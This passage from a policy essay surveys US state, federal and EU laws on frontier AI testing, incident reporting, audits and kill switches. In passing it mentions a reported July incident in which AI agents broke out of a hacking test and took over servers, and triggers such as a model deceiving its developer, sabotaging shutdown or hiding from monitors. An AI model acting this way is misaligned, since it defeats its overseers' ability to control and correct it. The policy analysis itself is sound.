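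Security standards have the same strength and limit. Legislators could immediately require that any hacking test run on a closed network with live monitoring, and a developer that ignored the rule would have trouble defending a negligence claim. But a standard describes what worked against earlier models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that mandates can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then do nothing more. That danger is real when models change faster than the rules, but before July some developers were below any sensible baseline.

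### Laws that reach inside the laboratory

Klonick complains that most AI rules don't cover what companies do with models internally. Laws in three American states and the EU cover this to some extent.

| Law | Timing | Duties that can reach internal testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Plans and regular summaries covering risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Narrow definition of an incident |
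| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports within 72 or 24 hours | Mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits of compliance | An audit can confirm that a company follows a weak plan |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Duties mostly depend on a model being on the EU market |

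Reports under California's law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, according to KQED. Besides incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, the law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that some of the agents' conduct in July was reportable. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but the work isn't finished.

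New York's law will be faster. The Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law covers models developed or operating even partly in New York and trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The quarterly summaries apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require companies to write down what they will do and tell officials when something goes badly wrong, but none specifies how a sandbox should work.

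Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiating the law. Their involvement may have made the law more workable, but it is also a reason to check whether the law requires more than the companies were already doing.

The EU's law has the largest penalties. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this power has applied since 2 August. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover OpenAI's prototype. It applies more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic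 about their safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### Switches and pauses

A kill switch is the remedy most closely tied to the special-danger view, since it assumes that a model may do something its maker can't prevent. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, restrict or shut down their own models. The government would not have direct control, but the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to act. The triggers include a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. Officials would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger.

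The bill would not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A kill switch would also have made little difference, because OpenAI could have ended its test at any time but didn't know it needed to. A shutdown power would be more useful against a model already in wide use whose developer was reluctant to withdraw it.

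The federal government may already have a rough version of this power. Klonick recounts that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called those controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. A statute that defines when the power can be used and allows orders to be challenged could therefore restrain officials as well as companies.

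Anthropic's draft bill would restrain officials the most, because it would let them halt a model only to prevent a very large disaster. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge for an order, and that other agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm notes that no disclosed incident has come close to that scale. Requiring a judge's order is a sensible check on rash officials, but a court hearing is slow compared with AI agents that can take over a company's servers in half a day.

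The case for a pause depends on what developers do with the time. On the ordinary-firm view, a pause should last until specific safeguards are in place, as OpenAI's did in September. If the danger comes from models that nobody knows how to make reliable, developers have no obvious date to resume, and 90 days may achieve very little. People who expect this tend to favour licensing or an outright ban. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a form of licensing through federal AI charters, under which high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. None of the four laws in the table requires developers to wait a fixed time between models.

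### What Congress has and hasn't passed

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the federal bills. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ends on 3 January. He will join the House Democratic leadership that month, which improves the bill's chances if it has to be reintroduced.

The main audit bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to the opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits of whether they follow it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether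 the framework is good enough, including for models used only inside the company. This would fill the gap in Illinois's law, because an auditor could then object to a bad framework. One concern in the newsletter is that there will be too few qualified assessors, which is plausible for such a new profession.

 

In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add containment language to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would expand incident reporting and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, but she had published only a summary.

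As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's version would let stronger state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that even the original version preserves generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence claims. A state statute written specifically to impose strict liability for AI testing, as Porcaro suggests, might be at greater risk of preemption.

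Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight, to the Department of Commerce within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The duty would apply only to models the department had designated as sufficiently dangerous. On 19 November, three House members from both parties published an outline of a broader safety bill, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). At the conference on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler did not expect it to.

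The main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Tam's *United States* lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. No agency can fine a company for ignoring it. But a company that publicly says it follows the accord and doesn't may face a claim for deceiving consumers, and a plaintiff in a negligence case could use the accord as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable.
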